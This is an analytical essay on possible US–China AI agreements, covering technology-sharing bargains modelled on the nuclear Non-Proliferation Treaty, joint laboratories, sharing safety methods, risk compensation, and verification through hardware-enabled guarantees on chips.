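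The incident channel would let one government tell the other, for example, that an AI system had broken into the other's networks by accident and not on orders. It would neither limit capabilities nor commit either side to sharing technology. Its value will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, which an investor quoted in the Straits Times considers the real questions.

Talks and hotlines could still be steps toward a limit. Scher and colleagues describe a path in which the United States and China start with declarations and limited exchanges of information, then set up secure channels, and only then negotiate a cap. They also mention a narrow limit on AI control over nuclear weapons that the two countries accepted in 2024. That limit restricts how they use AI but doesn't cap its capabilities. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen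 meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is an agreement between President Trump and six American technology companies, so it binds no other state. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It does not cap what the companies may build or require them to share their technology. The auditors resemble those in Scholefield and colleagues' treaty, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to make a company pause.

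## Sharing AI in exchange for restraint

A clean technology does more good as more countries use it. Members of a climate treaty may even want to give it to a country that has left, because that country's pollution harms them. A state that leads in AI, by contrast, benefits partly from its rivals being behind. If two armies have the same AI system, it gives neither an advantage over the other.

The American and Chinese governments both treat AI this way. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026). Both governments also restrict access to their best models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that American officials use export controls to decide which models companies may release and to whom, and that China is moving toward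 a similar system.

A leading state will therefore want something in return for sharing. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, studies a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stays out of the race for the most powerful AI.

### A race between two states

In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. At some point that neither can predict, a discovery turns out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the balance between them and ends the race. Each period has three steps:

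1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. The state with more knowledge decides whether to share any of it.

In one of the paper's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 to the leader in every later period if only the leader has it. If the leader shares it, each state gets 0.45, so sharing never adds to the total. This is a harsh assumption, since a model that helped to find new medicines would be useful in both countries. The state that reaches transformative AI first gains 1 in every later period, and the other loses 4.

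Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader keeps its final discovery, so the laggard is certain to lose the race. In return, the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology. Both states also suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is doing research.

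### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In the same example, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery each period, and each advance beyond the leader's knowledge has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative. Solving the model for these values gives the following results, with gains measured in periods of research cost.

| Leader's advantage in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Outcome |
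| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | The deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | The leader stops sharing |

For some parameter values, the leader will agree to share its discoveries and the laggard will agree to stop racing only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, its chance of winning is too good for it to give up. If it is three behind, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. For other values, more than one gap can work.

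The effect of the gap between the leader and the laggard depends on how much ordinary AI discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that falls far enough behind drops out by itself. If they are very valuable, the deal won't hold at any gap, because both states have too much to gain from breaking it. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will keep sharing even with a very distant laggard to avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would cause.

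High stakes can make the deal possible. If the loser of the race suffered a loss of 1 per period instead of 4, whichever state it was, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would no longer fear losing enough to share. Suppose instead that only the laggard's loss fell to 1, for example because the leader had convincingly promised not to abuse its victory. The leader would still share, and the laggard would accept a deal at a gap of one as well, so the deal would hold at a gap of one or two.

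Such a promise is hard to make believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit itself not to use a decisive advantage from AI against its adversaries. According to the paper, this is feasible but difficult if adversaries are very confident that the United States would gain that advantage and use it against them, and the prospects are better if they are unsure.

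The deal also becomes harder as transformative AI gets closer. If each advance had a 30 per cent chance of being the decisive one, the laggard in the example would accept only if it were at least five discoveries behind, while the leader would share only if the gap were three or less, so no gap would suit both. In the model this chance never changes, so a deal that works at the start keeps working. Real governments revise their expectations, and a bargain they signed when the breakthrough seemed distant could collapse once they thought it was near.

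It is also hard to say where the United States and China stand on this scale. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, but nobody knows how many discoveries that represents or what each is worth.

### Why paying the laggard can fail

The leader could offer money instead of technology. Suppose it is two steps ahead and promises to pay the laggard at the end of every year in which the laggard does no research. The gap then grows by one step a year. Once it reaches five steps, the laggard would have so little chance of winning that it would drop out even without being paid.

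1. At the end of the third year, the gap reaches five. The laggard is no longer a threat, so the leader keeps the money.
2. The laggard foresees this and starts racing at the beginning of the third year.
3. The leader foresees that too, so it has no reason to pay at the end of the second year.
4. The laggard then has no reason to hold back in the second year, and the same reasoning rules out the first.

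A single large payment in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

If the leader shares technology instead, the gap stays at two. The laggard's threat to race is as credible in the tenth year as in the first, so the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing.

Paying the laggard for restraint can work if discoveries are rare, because the leader will need many years to get far enough ahead to stop paying, and the laggard may prefer to collect the payments until then. Stafford and Trager find some cases where both sharing and payments work and others where only payments do. Sharing works where payments fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off.

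The argument against money also depends on racing being the laggard's only threat. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes another, in which China would sabotage an American superintelligence project to avoid ending up almost powerless, and the United States would back down to avoid a world war. A laggard capable of such sabotage would keep its leverage as the gap widened, giving the leader a lasting reason to keep paying, although the threat itself could start the war it is meant to prevent.

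### What happens when cheating is hard to see

In the cases discussed so far, each state could watch the other. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Fox News in September 2026 that this would be impossible with China because "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

Stafford and Trager first consider a case in which the laggard can do research in secret. A laggard that cheats still receives the leader's discoveries and might win the race. But it can't make much use of its own discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose its research. For some parameter values, the laggard does better by cheating, and a leader that expected this would not agree to the deal. For others, the laggard complies even without monitoring, for instance because transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are very harmful.

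They then assume that the leader can hide its discoveries. The laggard can no longer demand an old discovery each time the leader makes a new one, so the leader hands one over at fixed intervals. Suppose the leader has an even chance of making a discovery each year and must hand one over every two years. It has a one in four chance of making no discovery in that time, and the same chance of making two, so the gap between the two sides can shrink or grow. If the gap closes completely, the leader has nothing left to hand over, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader has been unlucky or is cheating.

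The deal can also survive this for some values, though that doesn't show how likely those values are. The paper never considers the case where both states are blind at once, which would be closer to the situation Sacks describes.

A laggard also needs time to carry out its threat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that mutual restraint holds only while each country can respond to a secret advance by the other. It applies this test to "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Suppose inspectors need six months to discover a secret project and the other side needs another year to catch up. That makes 18 months in total, so the agreement is safe if the project needs two years to produce a decisive advantage, but not if it needs only one year.

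### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their precedent. Under the treaty, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers promised to share civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps members with reactor safety and inspects their facilities.

The first draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not offer nuclear technology in exchange for restraint. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed only to stop the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them. Some of these countries had bargaining power because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added articles that protected civilian nuclear work and promised the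 exchange of equipment and information, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because these countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but not so close that they preferred to keep developing one.

The political scientist Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a bargain of this kind. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Rebecca Davis Gibbons finds that the link between help and membership tightened after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. Most major suppliers then made their help conditional on joining a non-proliferation agreement, and the prospect of that help persuaded some states to join.

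In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within ten years. Today there are nine, although about 40 countries could build the weapons. It is hard to know how much civilian nuclear assistance helped to keep the number low, and it may even have worked against the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Matthew Fuhrmann, Matthew Kroenig, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which suggest that countries receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons and eventually to get them. Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate over whether the whole arrangement has done more harm than good.

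Both findings are hard to interpret because of selection effects. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor, and a government that has never wanted a bomb gives up nothing by signing.

Another explanation is that countries under an American or Soviet "nuclear umbrella" could give up their own weapons because a stronger ally had promised to defend them. Neither the United States nor China has a stronger ally that could protect it if it gave up advanced AI. The treaty is therefore better evidence of what smaller countries might accept than of what the two leading AI powers might offer each other.

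The nuclear bargain also relied on a fairly clear line between what members could and could not do. Inspectors can check whether a country is diverting fuel from its reactors. A similar line would be harder to draw for AI, because the research that improves a laggard's coding assistants may also bring it closer to transformative AI.

### Proposals to share AI's benefits

The Centre for the Governance of AI report *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that a leading state could share. The table's last column applies Stafford and Trager's reasoning to each.

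| What the leader shares | Examples | Effect on the recipient's ability to race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resources | Chips, data, training methods | Increases it |
| Access | Use of a finished model over the internet | Changes it little |
| Proceeds | Part of AI companies' profits or of tax revenue | Changes it little, unless the recipient spends the money on AI |

Access to its AI is the safest of these options for the leader, which can switch it off if the recipient misbehaves. But for a rival, access has the same weakness as money, because the gap between them keeps growing and the leader can eventually withdraw access without fearing a race. Sharing training methods would preserve the rival's threat to race, which is why a leader would be reluctant to do it.

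This matters less for countries that could not build frontier AI anyway. Dennis and colleagues suggest giving them access if they follow international safety standards, which would make AI a club good. They mention a proposal for an American-led programme like Atoms for Peace, which promoted civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose non-members would face restrictions on buying the most advanced chips.

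Recipients have reason to doubt promises to share AI. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid, and only a handful have done so. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million to spread AI in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2027 a leading developer might spend ten times that on computing for a single training run. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, published later in 2025, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues still found no systematic mechanism for spreading AI's benefits.

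If a recipient comes to rely on foreign AI for its public services, the leader could also threaten to cut off access unless the recipient makes new concessions, much like the hold-up problem in climate treaties. Dennis and colleagues compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious over time.

The offer may also be worth little if the technology is available anyway. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and MacCarthy cites an estimate that these models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. A country that can download a good model for free won't promise much to get a slightly better one. That would change if China stopped letting people download its best models, as MacCarthy expects it to.

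China made its own offer in July 2025, when its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization whose aims include sharing technology. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, considers those aims familiar and thinks the point of the proposal is the institution itself.

### Does sharing speed up rivals?

The main objection to all these plans is that they would help a rival catch up. In Stafford and Trager's bargain this doesn't happen, because the laggard receives discoveries no faster than it would have made them itself. In the example above, the laggard would make a discovery in 40 per cent of periods if it raced, but receives one in only 36 per cent under the deal. The objection is stronger if the laggard would otherwise have slowed down or dropped out, since the leader would then be helping a state that was no longer racing.

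The objection also applies if the leader shares more than the deal requires. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could narrow the gap and draw a state into a race it would otherwise avoid. Whether this is dangerous depends on how hostile the two sides are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. More capability could therefore make a very hostile laggard more willing to take risks.

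*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can either raise or lower the danger. States can feel less pressure to race if they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. A sharing deal would almost inevitably reveal the gap, because the two sides have to agree on what the leader must share.

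AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of the chips that American companies may export to the performance of China's own chips, so that the American advantage stays fixed. This resembles the constant gap in Stafford and Trager's model, except that China would not have to promise anything in return. Limiting quality alone would not fix the gap, because enough older chips can make up for the lack of newer ones, and Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips.

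Sharing AI with many countries creates a further risk, because each new developer adds to the competition and makes misuse harder to control. A leader can reduce that risk by sharing access to a model rather than the model itself, or by sharing only methods for making AI safe, though even these methods can help a rival build more powerful systems.

A sharing deal also leaves the leader free to continue at full speed. It reduces the number of states in the race, and perhaps the pressure to cut corners, but unlike a cap, it doesn't give anyone more time to prepare. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a total ban might be better for humanity if a technology is dangerous enough. Their model counts only the two states' gains and losses, so it doesn't show whether other countries would benefit from the deal.

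### A joint project

Stafford and Trager's bargain requires the laggard to agree to lose the race, which China probably would not do. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any AI slowdown deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to offer a mutual deal and threaten to throttle trade if China refuses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that China would regard any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it associates with the decline of the Soviet Union.

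A joint laboratory would avoid the problem by giving both countries the same AI at the same time. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Other plans, such as the "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" and "Multinational AGI Consortium" listed by Scholefield and colleagues, would include more countries and pool money and talent.

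The leader would give up the most. In the example with a gap of two, it has a 76 per cent chance of winning a race. If it shared everything with its partner and the laboratory then broke up, they would start level and its chance would fall to 50 per cent. In Hoel and de Zeeuw's climate models, members stay in a research coalition because the research would stop if they left. But a country that left a joint AI laboratory could take what it had learned and continue alone, and the former laggard would be much better able to do so than before. The partners might therefore hold back their best people and ideas, as companies often do in joint ventures with competitors.

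Either partner in a joint laboratory could still run a secret project. Unless inspectors can rule this out, each partner will suspect the other, and the laboratory could become one more competitor in the race. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting their treaty's restrictions. By then inspectors would already be counting chips and visiting data centres, so a secret project would be harder to hide.

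The closest precedent, the Baruch Plan, never took effect. The United States proposed it in 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority and share its peaceful benefits. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes of this kind can attract broad support. But the plan asked the Soviet Union to accept inspections and give up its own programme while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

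## AI safety and verification methods as the subject of an agreement

States could share only the methods that make AI safer, or jointly build tools for checking one another's promises, rather than share everything through a joint laboratory. The main obstacle to sharing AI itself is that the leading state benefits from its rival being behind. This matters less for safety methods and verification tools, because an AI accident can harm people in every country. The leading state may therefore want its rival to be careful even while hoping to stay ahead.

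Suppose a state that uses a certain safety method prevents harm worth 2 to itself and 2 to its rival, but loses 1 because the method slows its work. Each state then gains 1 by using the method, whatever the other does. A leader that already has the method gains 2 by giving it to the laggard for free, and neither state has a reason to stop using it later.

If using the method lowered a state's payoff by 3, each state would rather leave its use to the other, and they would be back to free-riding. If using it lowered the payoff by 1 but also made the laggard's systems more capable, which lowered the leader's payoff by 3, the leader would keep the method to itself.

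Even a method that takes few resources and does no harm is a poor way to secure restraint from the laggard. The leader would hurt itself by withholding the method, so the laggard can expect to receive it without promising anything in return.

### Methods that also make AI more capable

Many safety methods improve a rival's systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that also raises performance. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Testing can also raise performance, because evaluators look for ways to get the best results from a model. For instance, telling a model to think step by step improved results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have that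 instruction built in.

Developers will adopt safety methods that improve performance even without a treaty, but these are also the methods a leader has most reason to keep to itself. A method that only reduces risk gives a rival no advantage, but the rival has to give up time or money to use it. The best candidates for an agreement are therefore methods that only reduce risk and take very little time or money to use.

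Bucknall and colleagues describe four dangers in cooperating with a rival on safety research. The work might advance AI everywhere, or it might help the rival most. It might reveal secrets unrelated to the research, such as the weak points in a country's computer networks. A partner could also abuse its access, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden way into a shared system. The table gives examples from the four research areas they examine.

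| Area | What rivals could work on together | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Ways to check how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner plants a backdoor |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build more capable or harmful systems |
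| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Partners reveal how to get more out of a model, or what they know about weapons |

They judge verification and protocols to be the less challenging areas, but they compare only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits. An area is often safe to share because it contains little worth keeping secret. Protocols mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Rivals could safely test together whether a model gives false or biased answers, but they would want to keep secret their tests for cyberattacks, which matter more for preventing a catastrophe. An agreement limited to the easy subjects could prove stable but shallow, like the carbon capture forum.

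Some of the easy subjects are still useful. For example, the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in 2026 will need a shared definition of an incident.

### Nuclear locks and tacit knowledge

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from launching or detonating a nuclear weapon without a secret code. It did so because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

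Jeffrey Ding compared four cases of nuclear safety and security assistance in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He found that states could pass on simple methods, whereas complex ones required trust between scientists. Complex methods depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and can't easily write down. An engineer could explain the idea of a code lock for a warhead in an afternoon, but helping a rival fit one that a skilled thief couldn't bypass might mean discussing how the warhead works. The scientists on both sides would then have to trust each other not to pry.

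AI safety methods probably divide in a similar way. A researcher can publish the idea behind a training method, but making it work on a frontier model takes know-how about data and training that would also help build a more powerful model.

American and Chinese scientists have working relationships to build on. They collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Since 2017, American papers on AI safety have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most of these papers have no foreign co-author. Such contacts can also advance AI itself, as when a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced a neural network design in 2015 that greatly advanced the field.

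Trust between scientists is also vulnerable to politics. China, one of Ding's four cases, opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing with the United States in 2016. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Such meetings help maintain relationships, but the experts can't hand over sensitive technology without their governments' permission.

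### Exchanges between state institutes

When Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025, AI safety institutes cooperated mostly with those of allied countries. The American and British institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. An international network of institutes had also run a pilot test with two software tools, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. Each country had built its tool alone before the others used it.

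These exchanges show that institutes can work together on a model before the public sees it. They provide little evidence about whether rivals could do the same, because Britain's institute posed no threat to the American lead in AI. China and the United States have both contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety, along with about 30 countries. But the report reviews existing research, so contributing did not require either country to reveal how it tests its own models. The exchange of testing practices that Washington hopes for from its new dialogue with Beijing could go further, depending on how much detail each side is willing to give.

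### When a safer technology leads to more accidents

The most serious objection to sharing safety methods is that states may respond by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. For example, a government with better locks on its nuclear weapons might station more of them close to the front.

Stafford and colleagues model a race between two states to use a new technology. A state has to reach the highest of three levels of knowledge before the technology is completely safe. Until then, the state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version improves its odds in the race but carries a greater risk of an accident that would hurt both states.

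The table applies the model to a leader at the second level of knowledge and a laggard at the first. It uses the paper's values, including a 5 per cent chance of disaster each time a state uses the weaker version. Losing the race is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster with moderate enmity and 60 per cent as bad with high enmity. Where the model allows more than one outcome, the table shows the safest.

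| Chance of disaster each time a state uses its most powerful version | Overall chance of disaster, moderate enmity | Overall chance of disaster, high enmity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

If the two states share a method that reduces the danger of their most powerful versions from 25 to 10 per cent, the overall chance of disaster nearly triples when enmity is moderate. This is because both states now use their most powerful version straight away, while at 25 per cent the leader waited and the laggard did nothing. When enmity is high, the same method cuts the overall risk by more than half, because both states were already using their most powerful versions and can't become more reckless.

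This means that safety methods may do more good between bitter enemies than between moderate rivals, but also that a modest improvement can be worse than none. When enmity is high, reducing the danger from 40 to 25 per cent more than triples the overall risk, while reducing it to 6 per cent brings the overall risk below its original level.

The effect also depends on which version the method improves. With moderate enmity and a 25 per cent danger from the most powerful version, a method that reduced the weaker version's danger from 5 to 1 per cent would prompt the leader to use the weaker version instead of waiting. The overall chance of disaster would still fall, from 3.7 to 1.6 per cent. States could therefore start by sharing methods that suit less powerful systems. They could also share methods for powerful systems while limiting the use of those systems, which would combine a technology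 agreement with a limits agreement.

The model probably overstates the harm from risk compensation, because the only benefit it counts from using the technology is winning. If safer AI led two countries to use it more widely in medicine, some additional risk might be worth accepting. But regardless of these numbers, a treaty that makes AI safer to use can't assume that states will keep using it as cautiously as before.

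### What rivals learn about each other

Joint safety work can also show each side how advanced the other is. As the last section described, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that such information can raise or lower the danger, depending largely on how surely the state with the better technology wins.

In their model, each state chooses how much performance to give up for safety. Suppose complete safety requires giving up one unit of performance, a state half a unit ahead has an 88 per cent chance of winning, and each state considers losing as bad as a disaster. If both know they are equally capable, each goes only halfway to complete safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If they know one is a full unit ahead, the leader can choose complete safety and still win about 78 per cent of the time. The chance of disaster then falls to 15 per cent, all of it from the laggard.

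In a more decisive race, where a half-unit lead gives a 98 per cent chance of winning, the risk rises to 75 per cent for the equal states but only to 19 per cent for the unequal ones. Learning that the race is close is therefore much more dangerous when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own, except in highly decisive races.

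The race for the atomic bomb shows how ignorance can be dangerous. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, feared an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had encouraged the American programme, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

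The loser of the race may also be able to cause a disaster, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger grows with the loser's influence on safety relative to the winner's. Each state's caution then protects it less and partly benefits its rival. A shared safety method would help most in such a race if it burdened both states so little that they would use it voluntarily.

### Verification tools

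States could also develop ways to check each other's claims, such as how much compute they used to train a model. Verification tools are unusually well suited to an agreement because a state gains very little by keeping one to itself. The United States can't reassure China with a device that only Americans have examined. Each side therefore wants the other to understand and trust the tool.

Similarly, the two superpowers worked together during the Cold War on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests. Bucknall and colleagues say this helped arms control agreements progress.

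Verification need not reveal everything a state has. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors with an agreed limit on resolution. An AI tool might likewise confirm that a training run stayed below a cap without revealing what the developer was training. Checking a claim like this is also unlikely to make AI more capable.

A partner could still hide a flaw in a jointly developed tool and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying anyone who finds a flaw, which would make such cheating harder.

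Verification tools reduce what a state can gain by breaking an agreement, as compliance technology does in climate treaties. They don't make AI itself safer or give a state a reason to want a limit.

### How much detection does an agreement need?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out when that reduction would be enough. They assume that two equal states have agreed to restrain their AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If either breaks it, both race. Winning the race is worth more than 1, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. A state will comply if

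$$\text{value of winning} \times (1 - \text{chance of catastrophe}) \times \text{chance of winning} < 1 .$$

The chance of winning refers to the state that breaks the agreement first. That chance would be close to 50 per cent if its rival noticed at once, and it rises the longer the cheating stays hidden. The table shows how high it can go before cheating becomes worthwhile.

| Value of winning | Limit if the chance of catastrophe is 10% | Limit if it is one in three |
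| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 37% | 50% |

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. On those assumptions, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74 per cent, and they think good verification could probably keep it below that. Verification could not save an agreement if this limit were 37 per cent, because a state would gain by starting a race even on level terms. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a race on level terms becomes worthwhile once winning is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as the agreement.

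The assumption that losing is as bad as a catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it is. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a government would probably rather be dominated by a rival than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74 per cent limit would fall to 61 per cent.

A state that is already ahead may not sign. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, and the agreement is worth no more to it than to its rival. It will then sign only if it thinks a race has more than about a 17 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Otherwise, the rival would have to offer it something extra.

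### Hardware that enforces the rules

Aarne and Petrie focus on a proposed device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which would place a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could report what the chip had done and leave states to respond to violations. Or it could enforce the rules itself, for example by blocking the training of a model above a compute cap unless the model had passed certain safety checks.

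An agreement that relies on reports alone could collapse suddenly, because each state would still own many chips that it could switch to banned work overnight. The resulting race might be more dangerous than if there had never been an agreement. If the chips themselves enforced the rules, a state that wanted to leave would first have to make new chips without the enforcement device, which would give the others time to react.

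Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reports would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves. Under the first, rivals could start racing as soon as they discovered that a state was cheating. Under the second, if a state secretly found a way around the enforcement, its rivals' chips would still be locked. If breaking an agreement based on reports gives a state a 60 per cent chance of winning, and secretly getting around enforcement gives it an 80 per cent chance, then with Aarne and Petrie's other values the first kind of cheating is worth 0.81 and the second 1.08, compared with 1 for complying.

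This comparison leaves out how often a state would be able to cheat. A state could cheat on any day under an agreement based on reports, but it might never find a flaw in well-designed hardware that enforces the limits. If the chance of finding one were small, an agreement enforced by hardware could last longer than one based on reports, despite the larger reward for breaking it. Governments might still refuse to sign, because they couldn't rule out that a rival would unlock its chips while theirs stayed locked.

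The danger of a sudden collapse could also help to prevent one by making cheating less attractive, but only if governments recognise the danger. For a government with a 70 per cent chance of winning a race, cheating is worth about 0.95 if the race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, but only about 0.74 if that risk is 30 per cent.

Hardware that enforces an agreement would be clearly better than verification alone if a state could gain a decisive advantage before others had time to respond. If verification were near-instant, the state would have to gain that advantage within hours, which Aarne and Petrie don't consider plausible at present.

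Such hardware could also change what happens when states disagree about revising a compute cap. In the draft treaty discussed earlier, an emergency reduction lapses unless both the United States and China approve it. The chips could instead enforce rules that expire, reverting to stricter ones unless the parties sign a replacement. But a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could then refuse to sign and leave other states' chips restricted. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the parties extend the current rules, though that could let a state keep using looser rules after agreeing to tighten them.

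### What nobody has built yet

The complete device was still a proposal when Aarne and Petrie wrote about it in April 2025. Companies sell security processors for chips, but design them for commercial use, where attackers are usually less capable than an intelligence agency. Engineers can check software and circuit designs fairly thoroughly, but the science of tamper-proof cases is less developed.

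Each side would also have to trust a device that the other might have helped to design. Observers have long suspected the American National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards on purpose. Rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would shut down if the processors' outputs differed. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this raises the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Both blocs would still have to trust the case around the processors, or put one case inside another.

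The rules may be hard to write because a chip can count calculations but often can't detect whether someone will use the results to cause harm. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying compute use are at an early stage and that mathematical proofs about how language models will behave are severely underdeveloped.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they took apart one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered devices, and a more than 99 per cent chance if there were 5,000. This would make it risky to tamper with enough chips for a large training run. But a thief might need only one tampered device to extract a powerful model, and the inspectors would have a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

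Older chips would not have the device. States would have to register large stocks of these chips and probably could not find every small one. As training becomes more efficient, chips without the device could produce increasingly powerful models, so the device would slow the weakening of a compute cap but not stop it.
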